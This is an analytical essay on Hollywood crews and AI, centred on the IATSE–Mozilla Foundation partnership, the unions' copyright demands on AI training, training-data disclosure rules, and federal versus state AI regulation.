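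Disney and Adobe announced a multi-year partnership on 9 November. Adobe will help Disney build generative models of its characters, settings and visual styles. Disney's theme park designers already use one of the models to turn hand-drawn sketches into finished images. *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (TheWrap, 2026) quotes the companies describing the models as "human-centered and artist-led". *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang, 2026) contrasts Disney's growing investment in automation with its continuing layoffs. These accounts could both be accurate, since artists can lead the work even if fewer of them are needed.

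Netflix went further than a partnership in March, when it paid $587 million for InterPositive, an AI company with fewer than 20 employees, according to eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026). Netflix said in July that it had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles, mostly in post-production. Many post-production workers are editors, sound crews and effects artists, and crews are often the first people whose work changes when executives make AI deals.

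The same article describes a joint venture between the AI company Luma and the producer Jon Erwin's Wonder Project. Its system surrounds filmed actors with AI-generated settings within minutes. Erwin said this preserves the core of filmmaking. He defined that core as the relationship between the actor, the director and the camera, which leaves out set builders.

### Contacts between technologists and crews

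Some crew members have worked directly with AI developers. The best example is "Dear Upstairs Neighbors," a film for which working animators and DeepMind engineers developed the methods together. The animators could influence the tools while the engineers were still building them, which is what Arnold wants for IATSE's members. But they took part as employees on one film, not as chosen representatives of other animators.

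Arnold spoke to machine learning researchers about crews at a workshop in 2024. The following July, the Cinematography Mailing List's *Cinematographers and AI* (2025) advertised an online session on how cinematographers and AI technologists could be partners. The speaker, Maddie Hong, had worked for Microsoft and on technology teams at studios including Netflix. Such talks are useful, but they are a much smaller commitment than a stake in a studio.

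Unions have also made agreements with technology companies. The AFL-CIO's agreement with Microsoft includes IATSE, at least formally. In October 2026, the Writers Guild of America East arranged free access for its members to Cloak, software that scrambles scripts so that most AI models can't read them. Phillips (2026), in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*, reports that non-members who register scripts with the guild can add it for $10.

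Training is harder to assess. Software companies have long taught editors and artists to use their products, and AI companies have an obvious reason to do the same. Such courses would count against Bhorat's claim if he meant only that the industry ignores crews, but would matter less if he meant that crews have no say, because developers have usually decided what a tool will do before they teach people to use it.

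### How far the claim holds

Bhorat is right about the most visible efforts. Context's *Hollywood animation, VFX unions fight AI job cut threat* reported that in early 2024 OpenAI was showing its video generator, Sora, to studios while the Animation Guild was still asking its members what worried them about AI. Two years later, Runway (2026) advertised its AI summit as a gathering of "leaders", with Kathleen Kennedy among the speakers. Even filmmakers who speak warmly of their crews can treat them mainly as recipients of the results. In Loving's (2026) *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*, the director Eliza McNitt said AI tools let her communicate "so much more clearly with my crew".

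His word "most" is plausible but can't be verified, because nobody has a full list of the industry's efforts. Journalists are also far more likely to report a $75 million investment than an afternoon an engineer spends with a sound crew. AI companies have a commercial reason to approach studios first, because studios choose and pay for the software.

That last point also weakens Bhorat's conclusion that the change has to happen below the line. An editor can help a developer improve a tool, but her studio still decides how many editors to hire afterwards.

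## What the two partners ask of lawmakers on copyright and AI

In November 2023 IATSE told senators that keeping copyright law strong was the most pressing thing Congress could do about AI. IATSE did not mention copyright when it announced its partnership with the Mozilla Foundation three years later. The omission may mean little in a short release, but the two organisations approach copyright differently. Film crews depend partly on money from licensing films, and Mozilla built its browser from software that anyone may copy.

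### Why crews without copyrights want strong copyright law

Under US law, a studio normally owns what its employees create for a film, from costume sketches to the final cut. But crews' health and pension plans receive residuals when the owner licenses a film to others, as Holtgrewe explained in her statement to the Senate forum. She called AI "the next frontier of large-scale online piracy".

Suppose a studio licenses an old film to a broadcaster for $1 million, and the union contract sends 5% of the fee (an invented rate) to the plans. The plans receive $50,000. If an AI company copies the same film from a pirate site to train a video generator, the plans receive nothing. They could lose more money later if audiences watched generated videos and broadcasters licensed fewer old films.

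Strong copyright would not guarantee crews a share of licensing money, however. It would let the studio refuse an AI company or set a price, without giving the costume designer any say. The 2024 studio contract has no rule on training, so a studio could argue that a training licence isn't a reuse that triggers residuals. Even if Congress gave IATSE everything it wanted on copyright, the union might still have to bargain for its members' share.

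### IATSE's demands

The details come from comments that IATSE and other entertainment unions sent to the US Copyright Office on 30 October 2023, through a department of the AFL-CIO. Holtgrewe quoted them at length. The unions wanted AI developers to get the copyright holder's permission before training on a work, pay for its use, and keep and disclose records of their training material. The other demands depend on disclosure, because a studio can't sue over copying it doesn't know about. The unions doubted that watermarks could replace disclosure, since people can remove them.

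They also opposed any expansion of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the harm to the work's market. AI developers generally argue that a model learns from works without reselling them. The unions replied that developers make complete copies of works they would otherwise have to pay for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks training is fair use because courts have long allowed copying for analysis. If the courts agree, existing law will already allow the training, so stopping an expansion of fair use won't help crews. IATSE would then need a new law that narrowed fair use or required payment.

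Under an opt-out system, which the unions reject, developers may train on any work unless its owner objects. An illustrator with 500 drawings online would have to send her objection to every developer, and would still miss the copies that fans had posted. The British government favoured such a system. In its consultation, 88% of 10,112 online responses called for licences in all cases and 3% chose the government's option, according to MLex's *UK AI copyright consultation shows vast majority want licenses in all cases* (2025). These figures suggest that IATSE's view is common among people who make a living from creative work, but they don't measure British opinion, because people who feel strongly are the most likely to answer a consultation.

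The unions also oppose compulsory licensing, in which the law lets anyone use a work for a fee without the owner's permission. They argued that such schemes had undervalued musical compositions. An Indian government committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence for AI training in December 2025, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

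A crew member might reasonably like this idea better than her union does, because she can't refuse a licence anyway and a law could send part of every fee straight to workers. But the unions' comments suggest that low fees would leave little to share, and that unions are better qualified than a new outside body to oversee collective licensing for their members.

### The union's position since 2023

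The Copyright Office released a "pre-publication version" of its study of AI training on 9 May 2025. The government fired the Librarian of Congress just before the release and Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, just after it, according to *Breaking News* in the Copyright Society's journal. Perlmutter sued. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and recommended letting a voluntary licensing market develop. That is fairly close to what the unions had asked for, but the study doesn't bind the courts.

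IATSE's position has changed little. The AFL-CIO's copyright principle, which Arnold quoted in her column for IATSE Local 695, links consent and payment for AI training to workers' healthcare and retirement security, much as Holtgrewe had. The federation did not specify in the principle whose consent it meant. In 2023 the unions had asked for the copyright holder's permission, which for most film work means the studio's. If the federation meant the artist's consent, it was asking for a right that most crew members have never had.

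### Open source and copyright

Open source software depends on copyright because programmers who own the copyright in their code can attach conditions to its use. Under the Mozilla Public License, anyone may use and change the code, but a company that changes a licensed file and distributes the result must share its changes to that file on the same terms. In effect, the programmers consent in advance to use by anyone who accepts those conditions. Nabiha Syed, the Mozilla Foundation's executive director, described such terms in April 2026 as "consent-forward".

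A programmer who shares code this way usually has another source of income, often a salary for writing it. A costume designer who let everyone use her drawings would also need other income. IATSE wants AI developers to ask for permission and pay, which is also a form of consent, but one that suits people who live on what they earn from their work.

In *Challenges to openness under U.S. copyright law* (2016), Mozilla objected to the law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, which it said "stifles fair use". A film teacher, for example, might have a legal right to show a clip but no legal way to copy it from a locked disc. In another post, Mozilla criticised "maximalist protection policies" while pointing out that it owns copyrights and trademarks itself. These criticisms don't establish what Mozilla thinks of training a commercial video generator on films, and it does not appear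 to have published a position on whether that is fair use.

Copyright is also missing from the main points of Mozilla's recent AI filings. Mozilla summarised its March 2025 advice to the White House as a call for openness, competition and accountability. It wanted public computing resources for researchers and no broad restrictions on open source AI. It also asked for apprenticeships and retraining, which IATSE would welcome. In the same consultation, OpenAI and Google asked to be allowed to train on copyrighted material, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*. Mozilla's summary includes neither that request nor one for the permission rule that IATSE wants.

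When the Mozilla Foundation published its eight rules for AI in Hollywood in October 2025, it urged policymakers to "think beyond copyright" and to base rules on human purpose, sustainable ecosystems and collective benefit. The Foundation probably meant that copyright is not enough, since one of the eight rules is that AI systems should trace and credit their sources. Crews have good reason to agree, because a law that helps only copyright owners helps crews indirectly at best. A film union could still read the phrase as a suggestion to care less about copyright, and this is the closest the two partners come to disagreeing.

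### Copyforward

IATSE and Mozilla had contact on this subject before they became partners. On 24 April 2026 the Foundation and two University of Southern California programmes held Copyforward, a symposium on AI and copyright, in Los Angeles. The event's Luma registration page lists IATSE as a participant, along with the actors' union, the law firm O'Melveny and Myers, and studio lawyers.

Ziyaad Bhorat said in the press release that intellectual property rules determine "whose work becomes someone else's asset", and that most artists see them only after others have made the decision. The Foundation also complained in the release that most artists are absent when others write the rules, although the Copyforward event was invitation-only. The Foundation does not appear to have published any recommendations from the event, so it is unclear whether the unions, studios and Mozilla agreed on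 anything.

### The Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla applies its ideas about consent in the Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace for AI training data that opened in November 2025. It grew partly out of Common Voice, to which more than half a million people have contributed. According to Gillin, some communities that had given recordings began to ask who profited when AI companies used them. Contributors to the Collective can therefore choose to share data openly, require credit, allow only research or education, limit use to certain regions, or ask for payment.

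IATSE members could use the Collective for work they own. For example, a group of sound recordists might pool recordings made in their own time, charging commercial developers but letting students use them for free. They could not include recordings made for a studio, because the studio would own them. Most of the crew work that AI companies want is in finished films, so the Collective can offer crews a model of consent but little income.

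The Mozilla Data Collective also controls only the data that people take from it. Its *Terms of Service* let users exploit a dataset only as the dataset's licence allows, but a developer who copies films from elsewhere never accepts those terms.

### Agreement on disclosure and consent

The partners agree most clearly on disclosure. Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation helped draft a blueprint for the training data summaries that the European Union's AI Act requires (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024). He and his co-authors tried to give copyright owners and others useful information while protecting privacy and trade secrets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits this work with influencing the EU's final template, but Open Future wrote the blueprint with Mozilla, so it is hardly a neutral judge.

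The results show that a disclosure law achieves little before anyone enforces it. The duty to publish training data summaries took effect in August 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded five published summaries. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. As of March 2026, they had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI that followed the template. The European Commission could not enforce the duty until later that year.

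Blankvoort and colleagues argued that large companies could publish good summaries, since small open source teams had already done so. IATSE could use that argument in Washington. But the unions asked for records of the materials used, and a summary can describe a developer's main sources without listing each film.

| Question | IATSE | Mozilla |
|---|---|---|
| Should developers disclose training data? | Yes, and keep records of it | Yes |
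| Who should give consent? | The copyright holder, before training | In its own marketplace, the contributor; no general rule proposed |
| Is AI training fair use? | Not as a rule, and Congress should not widen fair use | No apparent position |
| Should the law allow opt-out systems or compulsory licences? | No | No apparent position |
| Should the law favour open source AI? | No apparent position | Yes |

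The partners could come to disagree over the cost of permission. If a training licence cost $10,000 a film, a developer would pay $100 million for 10,000 films. Google could afford that but a university could not, and Mozilla wants more competition with the largest companies. Researchers interviewed for Mozilla's *AI training can undermine the open web* described a similar problem, in which websites that block AI companies from copying their pages often also shut out archives, independent developers and public-interest researchers.

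Copyright owners could reduce this conflict by giving researchers cheap or free licences, which IATSE's position allows. Open models are harder to deal with because anyone can download and keep a copy, so nobody could recall every copy if a court later found that the developer had trained the model on films illegally.

A model trained only on openly licensed work, whose owners have already given permission, would avoid both problems. Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI have published a paper in favour of datasets of such work. But copyright law would not limit how many illustrators a studio could replace with a model trained on them.

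### The attempt to ban state AI laws

In 2025 IATSE campaigned to keep Congress from blocking state rules on AI. The House's budget bill would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Lawyers call it pre-emption when federal law overrides state law in this way. The ban would have blocked new state protections for workers without adding federal ones, but it would not have cancelled the AI terms in IATSE's contracts, because a contract is not a state law.

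IATSE's political department asked members to contact their senators. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Arnold presented the vote to members as a return on their political donations. The union may well have helped, but no single group can take much credit for such a lopsided vote. According to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the fight against the ban. Tennessee has a large music industry and a law against AI copies of people's voices.

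Supporters of pre-emption tried again that November. House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, and President Trump backed the idea a day after the news came out (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Supporters had still not published the wording when Bullock (2025) described the attempt in *AI Federalism* a few days later. EFF opposed the plan in any form, including an executive order.

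Congress passed the defence bill without the proposed block on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so states can still legislate, though at greater risk.

A reasonable argument for a single national law is that film productions move between states, and a good federal rule would protect a grip in Georgia as well as one in California. Mozilla asked the White House for strong federal legislation, according to MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025). That request is compatible with IATSE's campaign as long as federal rules add to state protections or replace them with protections at least as strong.

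### State laws that affect crews

Since January 2026, California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. A separate bill, AB 412, carried over from 2025 into the 2026 session. It was mainly meant to let copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their works. EFF opposed it, arguing that the burden would fall hardest on small developers.

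AB 412 would be a good test of how far the partners agree. It would bring IATSE closer to the disclosure it wants, but it would burden the small developers whom Mozilla wants to help. Both might support a version with simpler duties for nonprofit researchers. Even then, most requests about films would have to come from studios, and a studio with its own AI deals might prefer not to ask. So a union would need the right to make requests on behalf of the people who worked on a film.

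State rules on AI in management would probably help film crews less. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss workers. Such a law could help IATSE members with permanent jobs at a broadcaster or theatre. But film crews usually get work through a department head who knows them, and lose it when the production ends or nobody hires them for the next one.
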